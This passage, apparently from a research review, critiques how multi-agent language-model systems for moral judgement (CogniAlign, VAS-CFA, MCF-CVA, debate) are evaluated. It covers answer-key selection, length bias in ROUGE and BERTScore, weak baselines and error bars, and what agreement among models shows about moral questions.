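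In Todorov and colleagues' own results, discussion reduced the distance from human preferences on gender from 0.112 to 0.005 and on age from 0.341 to 0.280. They suggest that real disagreement forces agents to weigh both sides, since the models often disagreed about age at the start. But the models disagreed just as often about dilemmas involving physical fitness, and discussion moved them further from human preferences on those. On moral text, the debate in Wu and colleagues' August paper scored only slightly above their best single agent.

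In Abrar's CogniAlign, four GPT-4o agents argue from neuroscience, psychology, sociology and evolutionary biology. All four judge an act by "survivability", meaning how far it helps individuals and societies to survive and do well. Each agent writes an argument, reads the others' and writes one rebuttal. An arbiter then lists the points of agreement and disagreement and gives a verdict. Abrar's broader argument for discussion is that other specialists will expose a weak argument, no agent has to defend a position it finds unsound, and people can inspect the whole exchange.

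In tests on more than 60 moral questions, CogniAlign scored higher than a single GPT-4o answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave all the scores on scales from 0 to 100, and the average gain was 16.2 points for analytic quality, 14.3 for breadth and 28.4 for depth of explanation. The scores mostly reflect how thorough and consistent the reasoning is, and none measures whether people agree with the verdict. CogniAlign's four arguments, four rebuttals and summary will naturally seem deeper than one answer, and they take nine model calls instead of one.

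In one of the two cases that Abrar presents in detail, the agents' discussion may have contributed little. A doctor in a remote village must respond to a healer who wants to sacrifice a healthy person to cure an epidemic. GPT-4o, answering alone, recommends pretending to cooperate while secretly undermining the ritual. All four CogniAlign agents choose conventional medicine in their opening arguments, before they read each other's, and their rebuttals mostly agree. No agent changes its view, so neither persuasion nor majority rule explains the result.

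The instruction to judge by survivability is a more likely cause. A researcher could test this by giving a single GPT-4o the same instruction and the four scientific perspectives. Abrar acknowledges that judging by survivability would favour prolonging a dying patient's life by a few weeks even if the treatment caused terrible pain. Agents that share this standard have little reason to object, however many rounds they discuss it.

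## Why results on the same test set may not be comparable

Comparing CogniAlign with GPT-4o is obviously uneven, because CogniAlign makes nine model calls and GPT-4o makes one. Comparisons on the Moral Integrity Corpus can also be uneven, but this is harder to see because every system answers questions from the same corpus and is evaluated on the same scores. One system may use the answer key to pick its reply, write shorter replies than the others, or receive information they lack. Using the answer key and writing shorter replies can each change BERTScore by about as much as the published methods differ. Nobody has measured the effect of the extra information.

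Much of the argument for combinatorial fusion over a trained aggregator depends on VAS-CFA's lead of only 0.0095 in BERTScore over CVA-GS-DYN, the better of the two IBM systems.

### Choosing a reply with the answer key

In VAS-CFA, each of the 26 groups of classifier columns selects claims. For each of the four ways of combining, Wu and colleagues compare these claims with the annotator's revised answer and keep the best one. This is reference-based selection, which means choosing among candidate outputs by comparing them with the reference answer used for the test. A real user's question has no reference answer, so the system could not do this in practice. The single agents and the merger of whole answers get one attempt per question, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the IBM systems get more.

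Keeping the best of several attempts raises the score even when the attempts are no better on average. Suppose the scores of $n$ different candidates vary independently around the same mean $\mu$, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best one is then

$$\mu + c_n \sigma,$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of candidates.

| Different candidates | $c_n$ | Gain if $\sigma = 0.005$ | Gain if $\sigma = 0.01$ |
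|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 26 | 1.98 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

With five different nominees and a spread of 0.01, selection alone would add about 0.012, more than VAS-CFA's lead over CVA-GS-DYN. The actual gain is unknown because Wu and colleagues report neither the spread nor how many of the 26 nominees differ. A spread of 0.01 is plausible. In the August paper, the best first-layer combination beat the best single column by 0.0093 for question 2835, though by only 0.0039 for question 822. A language model then rewrites the chosen claim, which may reduce the gain.

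Averaging ranks gives a BERTScore 0.0016 higher than averaging scores, but selection might explain this gain even if ranks don't pick better claims on average. If one column with widely spread probabilities dominates the average scores, most groups will nominate the same claim. Ranks give the other columns more influence, so the nominees should be more varied, and the best of a more varied set tends to score higher. With a BERTScore spread of 0.01, choosing from seven different nominees instead of five adds about 0.0019.

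As Wu and colleagues describe it, MCF-CVA's final step does not use the reference. If they followed this procedure for the whole test set, the comparison with VAS-CFA is unfair to MCF-CVA, which outperforms it by 0.0249 without using the reference. It is unclear whether they did, because their layer-by-layer results report the best combination at each layer.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the recipe on validation data. They would score all 104 recipes (for example, "average the ranks from the care and loyalty columns") on the corpus's 11,400 validation rows and run only the best one on the test rows. The best nominee is still worth reporting as an upper limit, but it should then be compared with a baseline that is also picked from several options, such as the best of the five agents' replies to each question.

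Wu and colleagues come close to this in a figure that compares MCF-CVA with the best base model on every question, and MCF-CVA scores higher on most of them. This is better evidence than a comparison with the loyalty agent's average, because the baseline is the best of five attempts. It is unclear whether the MCF-CVA results were also selected as the best of several, since the text describes the points as the final model and the caption calls them the "best MCF models".

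### Shorter replies score higher

The reference answers in the corpus are short, which favours short replies almost regardless of content. Wu and colleagues print every text in their recycling example, so it shows how much this matters for ROUGE-L. The reference has 12 words: "There could be a lot of pollution. Recycling helps conserve the environment."

| Text | Words | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
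|---|---|---|---|
| Care agent's full reply | 38 | 3 | 0.12 |
| MCF-CVA's final reply | 32 | 4 | 0.18 |
| The fairness agent's claim that recycling programs conserve the environment | 14 | 4 | 0.31 |
| The same claim cut to "Recycling programs help conserve the shared environment" | 7 | 4 | 0.42 |

The last text contains less information than the one above it but scores over a third higher. MCF-CVA's reply covers both ideas in the reference, pollution and conservation, but scores far lower than a half-sentence that covers only one.

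Brevity raises BERTScore too. In the ablation study, merging the five whole answers scores 0.8621 and full MCF-CVA scores 0.9098, a gain of 0.0477. A randomly chosen pair of claims scores 0.8827, so 43% of the gain comes without any ranking or fusion. The random pair also beats CVA-GS-DYN (0.8754) by almost as much as VAS-CFA does.

A random pair differs from five merged answers in more than length, since the cutting also removes connecting phrases and changes some wording. Comparing one random pair with two isolates the effect of length better, because both versions draw from the same pool of claims. On this corpus, the few extra claims in the second pair lower the score by 0.0126, which is more than the 0.0095 that separates VAS-CFA from the IBM system.

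The best number of claims seems to be about two. One-layer MCF-CVA, which uses pairs, scores 0.0158 higher than VAS-CFA, which uses single claims and has the answer key. Many references contain two ideas, including the one about recycling, so some of the gain may come from matching their format. The only published scores for one pair and two pairs come from the test set, so a designer who chose the higher-scoring option would be tuning reply length on test data.

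ROUGE can also favour long replies if researchers report recall instead of F1, because extra words in a reply never lower recall. Padhi and colleagues describe their four ROUGE scores as "recall-driven". However, their highest values are below 0.14, which looks more like F1, because a long chat reply would match more than a seventh of a 12-word reference through common words alone. Readers shouldn't have to guess which version was used before comparing the figures with Wu and colleagues' F1 scores.

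A fair test would give every system the same word limit, perhaps 15 words, and report the average answer length next to the score. Researchers could add a second run with no limit to see which systems write good longer answers, but they would need human raters, because comparing answers with short references doesn't measure whether a longer answer is more helpful.

### What each system receives

Even at equal length, the systems would be doing different tasks. The IBM column below follows the 2024 description by Dognin and colleagues.

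| | IBM system | VAS-CFA | MCF-CVA | Two-round debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the agents | PPO, on classifier rewards | DPO, on answer pairs | DPO, on answer pairs | DPO, on answer pairs |
| Moral profile from the corpus | Yes | No | No | No |
| Component trained to fuse or select | Aggregator, trained on reference answers | Classifier, trained on reference answers and their labels | Same classifier | None |
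| Help from an OpenAI model | No | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Reference answer used at test time | No | Yes | Not in the described final step | Not stated |

The moral profile could give the IBM system an advantage where the three annotators' answers conflict, because a profile derived from an annotator's own labels hints at which answer the test counts as correct. MCF-CVA, as described, receives no such hint, while VAS-CFA receives a stronger one from the reference answer itself. Researchers could measure how much the profile helps by rerunning the IBM aggregator with the profiles shuffled among the rows.

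GPT-4.1 nano, the OpenAI model that cuts the agents' replies into claims, may help the fusion systems more than its supporting role suggests. In the recycling example, it also adds content. The fairness agent writes that without recycling there would be more waste and "fewer efforts to conserve our shared environment". The claim attributed to this agent is that recycling programs help conserve the environment "by reducing waste and reusing materials", but no agent mentions reusing materials. In another claim, the care agent's phrase "the places they depend on" becomes "the environments", which happens to be much closer to a word in the reference.

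These changes are small and come from a single example, but the first is part of the pair that MCF-CVA selected. Crediting the result to five moral agents requires checking how much of it comes from the model that rewrites them.

The same problem affects the comparison with debate. The five debaters are copies of a 12-billion-parameter chatbot from 2023, and Wu and colleagues do not indicate that GPT-4.1 nano split, shortened or polished their final answers. MCF-CVA's lead of 0.04 over the debate therefore combines the effects of fusion, shorter replies and a second model. Splitting the debaters' revised answers into claims and picking a random pair would remove most of the last two effects. A random pair of claims from the agents' first answers scores 0.8827, compared with 0.8698 for the debate, so the editing may matter more than the "architecture" that Wu and colleagues credit.

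### Copied scores and conflicting measures

Wu and colleagues probably copied the IBM scores from an earlier paper instead of running the IBM systems again. In March, they cite the IBM work next to the figures and describe no new run. In August, they write that the two earlier methods "report" their BERTScores. Dognin and colleagues' 2024 paper gives only ROUGE scores, in a chart, so the likely source is the 2025 conference paper, *Contextual Value Alignment*. This isn't certain, because Djallel Bouneffouf of IBM co-wrote all these papers and the 2026 team may have had access to the old outputs.

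It matters because two teams with different BERTScore settings can score identical answers and get different numbers.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore also disagree about the IBM systems, which suggests that something differs between those results and Wu and colleagues' own. The two measures rank Wu and colleagues' systems (the five agents, the four versions of VAS-CFA and the merged whole answers) in the same order, except for two systems whose BERTScores differ by 0.0001. But IBM's CVA-GS scores 0.0198 below the merged whole answers on ROUGE-L and 0.0074 above them on BERTScore. Judging by the systems with a similar ROUGE-L, its BERTScore should be about 0.860, but it is 0.8728. CVA-GS-DYN's BERTScore is also higher than expected, but only by about 0.003.

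Different BERTScore settings could produce this result, although they would probably raise both IBM scores by similar amounts. Alternatively, an aggregator trained on the reference answers may learn to write similar kinds of sentences with different words, which BERTScore rewards more than ROUGE-L does. Averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but scoring all the systems' saved outputs with one version of the software could, and would take very little computation.

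Repeating the same baseline can also change the score. The baseline that merges the five agents' whole answers scored 0.0033 lower in the August paper than in the March paper, although the agents' own scores were identical in both. The drop may come from a different merging model or prompt. It is about twice the gap between ranks and scores that Wu and colleagues attribute to cognitive diversity.

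A smaller inconsistency is the size of the test set. In March, Wu and colleagues refer to a "test dataset of 113.8k prompt-response pairs", which is the size of the whole corpus, including the 91,000 training rows. This is probably a slip, since they also give the standard split and the August paper counts 11,375 test questions. If they did test on the whole corpus, the agents and the classifier would have been trained on most of the rows behind the March averages.

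### Which single model to beat

The published tables compare fusion with five single agents, all of them fine-tuned copies of an old model, and none of which were told to answer briefly. A few easy additions would make the comparison much more informative.

| Missing baseline | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The loyalty agent, told to answer in at most 15 words | The effect of short replies |
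| GPT-4.1 nano alone, with the same word limit | The contribution of the model that cuts and merges |
| GPT-4.1 nano alone, with a few training examples of reference answers | The effect of knowing the corpus's style |
| A current model with the same limit and examples | Whether five copies of an old model are still useful |

If GPT-4.1 nano alone scored about 0.91, the five moral agents would be adding little to the score. If it scored 0.87, Wu and colleagues would have much better evidence for fusion than they have now. A current model's score is harder to predict, because its answer may be more thoughtful but less like the reference. If people preferred that model's answers but it scored low, this would mostly show that BERTScore is a poor test of moral quality.

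Research on debate shows how easily the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each debate was adjusted to use about six model calls. The baselines included a single direct answer, chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to think step by step) and self-consistency (taking a majority vote over several chain-of-thought answers from one model).

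GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is a good example.

| Method | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3% |
| Five debate methods | 67.9% to 80.4% |
| Chain of thought | 80.7% |
| Self-consistency | 82.1% |

Debate methods usually beat a direct answer but rarely do significantly better than a single answer with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Zhang and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and no debate method significantly outperformed chain of thought in more than 20% of them. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat direct answers in 34 of 45 comparisons, so the earlier positive results were real but depended on a weak baseline. The moral agents in Wu and colleagues' tables are also weak baselines, since each gives one direct answer.

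Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of discussing them. Five copies of one model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers either took a majority vote at once or let the copies debate first. Average accuracy over the benchmarks was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
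| Majority vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The vote needs five model calls, while a debate in which five agents answer and then revise twice needs 15. Debate did worse on average even with at least three times as many calls.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent counts the others' answers as evidence. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to having seen three votes for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the correct answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of these are correct, which brings its count to six against four, still 60%. A particular debate may move towards the right or the wrong answer, but the expected belief stays the same. This result assumes that agents respond only to how many others chose each answer. If they can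 recognise a better argument, discussion can raise accuracy. The researchers also improved their debates by giving correct answers more influence.

The benchmark closest to moral judgement gave a different result. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, the best debate set-up matched people's choices 54.0% of the time with Llama, against 49.7% for the vote. With Qwen the figures were 50.7% and 48.7%. This is only weak support for debate on questions of value. The scores are all multiples of 1/300, so the test apparently had 300 items. The larger gap is then 13 items, or roughly one standard error if the two scores are independent. If each item is a choice between two replies, guessing would score 50%.

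Picking the best of nine set-ups on the test items has the same selection problem. The nine set-ups score 51.0% on average with Llama, slightly above the vote, and 48.4% with Qwen, slightly below it.

These experiments show that a method needs to beat the best low-compute use of one model, but they can't show that fusing moral agents is useless, because none of them involved written answers to moral dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues also found that every debate method improved when its agents could draw on different models, but neither the IBM system nor VAS-CFA uses different models for its moral agents.

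### What the error bars leave out

Sampling noise is probably the least of the problems. The right way to estimate it is to subtract one system's score from the other's on each question and look at how much the differences vary. Comparing the systems question by question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03, which is an assumption, the standard error of the average over 11,375 questions is

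$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{11{,}375}} \approx 0.0003.$$

This calculation treats every row as independent, but three rows usually share a prompt and a chatbot reply. If the differences were identical within each group of three, the test would contain only about 3,800 independent observations and the standard error would be 0.0005. VAS-CFA's lead of 0.0095 would still be 19 standard errors.

A significance test would almost certainly find that VAS-CFA's score is higher than CVA-GS-DYN's, but it would not show why. A selection gain of 0.012 does not shrink as questions are added, so a larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the biased gap.

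Results can also vary between training runs. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so training the same agent with a different seed, the number that controls these choices, gives a somewhat different model. The five agents' scores match to four decimal places in both 2026 papers, so the papers probably use the same five trained agents. If so, all the reported results depend on one training run per agent.

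Other work on value alignment suggests that this variation can be large. *C-VARC* (2025) presents a corpus of Chinese value rules and compares two ways of building the fine-tuning data, with three seeds for each. On CMoralEval, a Chinese moral benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 86.09 ± 0.60 with one and 83.12 ± 1.00 with the other. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the results had a margin of ±2.52 points. The better method won with all three seeds on both models, which is stronger evidence than one large test set would give. These are accuracy points on a different task, so they can't be converted into BERTScore.

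Suppose five runs of a fusion method beat a baseline by 0.006, 0.009, 0.004, 0.011 and 0.005. The average lead is 0.007, and the standard error across runs is 0.0013, about four times the sampling error above. The 95% interval is about 0.003 to 0.011. The lead would be real, but a paper that reported only the fourth run would overstate it by more than half.

### A fairer test

A study could fix most of these problems with the existing corpus and models:

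1. Train the five moral agents once per seed and give the same agents to every fusion method. The trained aggregator, VAS-CFA, MCF-CVA and the debate would then start from the same answers. Either every method receives the moral profile or none does.
2. Make every choice on the validation rows. This includes the recipe for combining columns, the number of claims, the diversity threshold and the wording of prompts. Each method then runs once on the test rows, with no access to the reference answers.
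3. Limit every reply to the same length, such as 15 words, and use the same model to shorten or polish replies for all systems. A random pair of claims and one short answer from each single model should appear in the results table.
4. Match the computation. As described, MCF-CVA makes about 11 model calls per question: five answers, five calls to cut them and one to merge. A single model could use 11 calls to write 11 short replies and submit the one most similar to the other ten, which requires no reference answer. Since calls to different models don't cost the same, the study should also report tokens and running costs.
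5. Score all the outputs together, with the same BERTScore settings, and publish the outputs. Report ROUGE-L as well.
6. Compare systems question by question, and keep the three rows for each prompt and reply together when estimating the sampling error. Repeat the whole procedure with at least five seeds, which means training 25 agents. That is affordable, because each agent is a small adapter that trains on one GPU.
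7. Have people compare the replies without knowing which system wrote them. For 400 questions, show the fusion method's reply and the best single model's reply in random order, and ask which gives the better moral advice. With one independent judgement per question, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points, so a preference of 55% to 45% would be just detectable. Several raters per question would also show where people disagree.

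The human comparison should matter most. If raters see no difference between two systems whose BERTScores differ by 0.01, the higher score is not a reason to choose the more complicated system.

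## What agreement among models shows about a moral question

Human raters could establish that people prefer a fused answer to a single agent's answer. They could not establish whether five agents that agree have found out anything about the moral question. The argument for relying on their agreement has four steps:

1. Each agent's judgement carries some moral information.
2. The agents make different mistakes.
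3. Fusion keeps the information and cancels the mistakes.
4. The fused answer is therefore closer to what people judge, or to what they should judge.

What counts as a mistake depends on the target in the last step, so the target has to come first.

### Majority, spread or correctness

Suppose 60 of 100 people think it acceptable to report the friend in the shop case. One system always answers "acceptable", and another gives that answer 60% of the time. The first always matches the majority but leaves out the other 40 people. The second reproduces the spread of opinion but matches the majority only 60% of the time. If reporting her is in fact unacceptable, the first system is always mistaken and the second is mistaken 60% of the time. Outvoting a dissenting agent removes an error if the system is meant to give the majority verdict, but may create one if it is meant to reproduce the spread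 of opinion.

Agreement among models is mainly evidence of the majority verdict. Russo and colleagues found that models came close to the human split when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but matched it less closely as people became more divided. On the most divided dilemmas, even the best models often kept to one verdict, usually "acceptable". Several models can therefore agree on a question that divides people evenly. Users least need advice on easy questions, where agreement among models is a fair guide to the majority verdict.

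Agreement can also be evidence of correctness, even without an answer key. If five witnesses who have never met describe the same car, the best explanation is usually that they saw it. Suppose each of five agents is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, their unanimity multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by $(0.7/0.3)^5$, or about 69. If all five repeat one source, their unanimity multiplies the odds by only 2.3. Language models learn from much of the same text, which could also explain their agreement. Agreement after discussion is even weaker evidence, because discussion can lead groups of models to accept more harm.

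The 70% is also a guess, because nobody can score an agent on moral correctness without first deciding which answers are correct. Where the training text reflects a common prejudice, the agents might be right less than half the time, and their agreement would then be evidence against the verdict. If there are no moral facts, as some philosophers hold, there is no correct verdict for them to reach.

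### What coherence buys

Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by putting "coherence over correctness" and offering their consensus as a reference point, not as the truth. That is enough to identify a model that disagrees with the rest of a panel and to give developers a repeatable standard for retraining it. The consensus also has some recognisable structure. Of any two theories, its verdicts correlate most under justice and virtue (0.83) and least under deontology and utilitarianism (0.55), which fits the familiar conflict between duties and consequences.

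Coherence among models can't show whether a model that disagrees with the rest is mistaken. Yuan and colleagues distinguish a plausible alternative view from a systematic divergence, which they think probably comes from misunderstanding a theory. But a model would also diverge systematically if it were the only one applying deontology properly.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) treats coherence as a minimum requirement for aligning a system with a target. In one test, an AI agent at a financial service has instructions to answer data policy questions with a link, but a customer wants a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 withheld them 85–90% of the time. Both models were fairly coherent despite these opposite choices, with nearly equal overall competence scores of 0.81 and 0.80.

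Decisiveness, one part of this minimum, also conflicts with matching the spread of opinion. Libert and colleagues score it as $1 - 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model takes a given action. A model that reproduced an even split among people would have $p = 0.5$ and score zero. Such a model is useless as an agent that must act, but it may be ideal for a researcher estimating public opinion.

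### Whether single judgements carry moral information

An agent's verdict carries moral information only if it depends on the morally relevant facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", along with rewritten versions that told the story differently but kept the conflict the same. They also tested changes in question format on a smaller sample.

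| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same model asked again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to persuade, such as that friends take the narrator's side | 10.8% |
| Neutral retelling in the first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Free advice instead of a choice among fixed verdicts | 55.0% |

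Small edits had no more effect than asking again, so the models aren't just reacting to every word. Some of the changes after a neutral retelling may even be reasonable, because a narrator's tone can be evidence of how they behaved. But giving the explanation first adds no moral evidence. (The last figure is less certain, since another model had to sort the free advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time.)

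The models were more consistent on clear cases. When the story changed, they changed 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party and 50.6% of verdicts that blamed everyone. Libert and colleagues found larger effects in their three simulated workplaces. Rewording a scenario without changing any relevant fact shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of nine models shifted by more than 50 points on at least one scenario.

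If this variation is noise that differs between agents, fusion can remove it. But a panel usually gets one wording and one format, which can push every agent the same way. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the format, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 moved the other way. Adding voters would not remove such a bias, but averaging each agent's answers over several wordings and formats might.

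### Averaging can create an order

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that this remedy has its own risk. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. They tested each model on all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. They switched off step-by-step reasoning and read the probability of each choice from the model's first token.

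If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Without this property, called transitivity, no ranking of the principles can explain the choices. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted weakly, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked violation at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 sets fitted when the threshold was 90%. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

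Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, but the averaged rankings matched none of the separate sets. An invented case shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that a model calls the first violation in a pair worse.

| | Care vs fairness | Fairness vs loyalty | Care vs loyalty | Result |
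|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Care, fairness, loyalty |

In the original order, the model treats care violations as worse than fairness violations, fairness as worse than loyalty, and loyalty as worse than care. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. The average of these two sets of judgements looks like the view of someone with settled priorities, although both sets are cyclic. Averaging can also turn two consistent sets into a cycle.

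Wasson and colleagues averaged one model's answers, but the arithmetic is the same for several agents. Methods that give every candidate an average score or rank, including combinatorial fusion, always produce an orderly ranking because numbers can be put in order. An orderly ranking is therefore no evidence that the agents had consistent priorities.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged order an artifact, which may be slightly too strong. Pure noise would not give four models nearly the same ranking, and most people in an earlier study also put physical care first and loyalty last. But people had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than to the principle. A useful check would be to compute a ranking from half of the acts and see whether it predicts the choices on the other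 half.

### Five agents and five outlooks

Models from different companies do disagree. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models choose among five verdicts, any two of them agreed on 63% to 77% of posts. But the voting experiments showed that models' errors overlap heavily. Their reasons overlap too, which matters because a vote can't add a consideration that every model leaves out. Russo and colleagues found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in models' explanations, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the values in models' explanations and 5.5% in people's.

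Five agents trained from one base model are even less likely to differ. Fine-tuning is meant to make them differ, and it may succeed, since one model can learn several roles. But an agent can also learn to talk about loyalty without giving it more weight. The pairs of acts from Wasson and colleagues would test this well. The loyalty agent should judge disloyalty worse in most of the six pairs that include it, whichever act comes first, and the other agents should not. If all five agents judge physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad, they would share one moral outlook and differ only in vocabulary.

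Wu and colleagues report no such test for their moral agents. This matters more if an agent votes on behalf of a value, because it then needs stable priorities. An agent that only suggests claims for a classifier to rank is useful as long as it brings up points the others miss.

Even five distinct agents might not cover the values people use. Russo and colleagues added value profiles to their prompts, drawn from a list of 60 values. The profiles helped most on the dilemmas that divided people most, where the average distance from human judgements fell from 0.31 to 0.05. They also tried profiles based on six moral foundations, once by having GPT-4 assign each of the 60 values to a foundation and once by using a dictionary of over 3,000 moral words, but neither version improved on the ordinary baselines.

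This suggests that moral foundations are too broad to serve as a panel's only categories, though it doesn't refute Moral Foundations Theory, which tries to explain where moral intuitions come from, not to predict verdicts on family quarrels. Autonomy, the most common value in both people's and models' explanations, fits best under liberty, but Wu and colleagues train no agent for liberty. A single care agent may also combine two different concerns. People rated violations of physical and emotional care almost equally severe, at 3.15 and 3.00 on average, but the four averaged rankings put physical care first and emotional care fifth or sixth.

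### When every theory agrees

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that a sensible method of combining agents' judgements can violate the weak Pareto principle from social choice theory. Under this seemingly obvious principle, if every agent prefers one option to another, the combined result should also rank it higher.

In their example, a small robot can put out only one of two fires in a hospital. The left room contains insulin, which is scarce because of a military blockade, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where they apply and calculates consequences otherwise, the scores are 4 and 3. The left room ranks higher under both theories. With a credence of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in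 the second, the expected choiceworthiness is 2.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so maximising it also selects the left room.

The robot, however, has too little computing power to make reliable predictions. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence behind each calculated rating by 0.1. They don't reduce the credence behind the two-level theory's rating of the right room, because that rating comes from a rule about saving lives. Then they rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1.

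| | Left: credence | Left: rating | Right: credence | Right: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The right room now wins, although both theories still rank the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. At the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, mainly because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Here the right room wins because most of its weight falls on the theory that assigns higher numbers to both rooms.

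The Berkeley comparison can also count against their conclusion, because the pooled figure there was misleading. That would suggest trusting the separate theories and choosing the left room. The result also depends on where each theory sets its zero. If act utilitarianism rated the rooms 4 and 3 instead of 1 and 0, its preference would be just as strong, but the totals would be 4.0 and 3.0 and the left room would win. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding a constant to one theory's ratings could never change the winner.

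A simpler way to handle the robot's uncertainty would be to lower the value it expects from the insulin, since the blockade may soon end. The theories might then no longer agree on the left room. Szabo and Modgil's broader point would still hold, which is that agreement deserves less trust when everyone relies on the same shaky prediction. In the shop case, all five agents might recommend reporting the friend because they assume that the manager will only give her a warning. If the shop dismisses staff for any theft, all five have missed the main consequence.

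### Majorities on separate claims

Fusion can also lose information by breaking an answer into parts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied groups that vote on several connected claims. Suppose three agents in the shop case accept that the user should report her friend if and only if the theft is serious enough to need action and a private talk would not be enough.

| Agent | Serious enough to need action? | Private talk not enough? | Report her? |
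|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | No | No |
| Care | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's judgements are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for reporting her and still rejects the report. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma, and they proved that no voting rule meeting a few modest requirements can always avoid it. If the group votes only on the conclusion, the result is "do not report", with no agreed reason. If it votes on the two conditions and derives the conclusion from them, the result is "report", which two of the three agents rejected.

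Answers assembled from moral units carry a similar risk, even though a classifier chooses the units and no agent votes. MCF-CVA might combine the fairness agent's claim that the theft needs action with the care agent's claim that a private talk would not be enough. The merged reply would then amount to advice that the user report her friend, though both agents reject that. VAS-CFA avoids contradictory pairs by using a single claim, but that claim can also mislead. "The theft is serious enough to need action" sounds like advice to report the friend, but the fairness agent gave it as a reason to talk to the friend.

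It is unclear how often this happens, because the published tests compare replies only with an annotator's answer. Researchers could easily find out by showing each merged reply to the five agents and asking whether they accept it. In the example above, only the authority agent would accept the merged reply, and it supplied neither of the claims.
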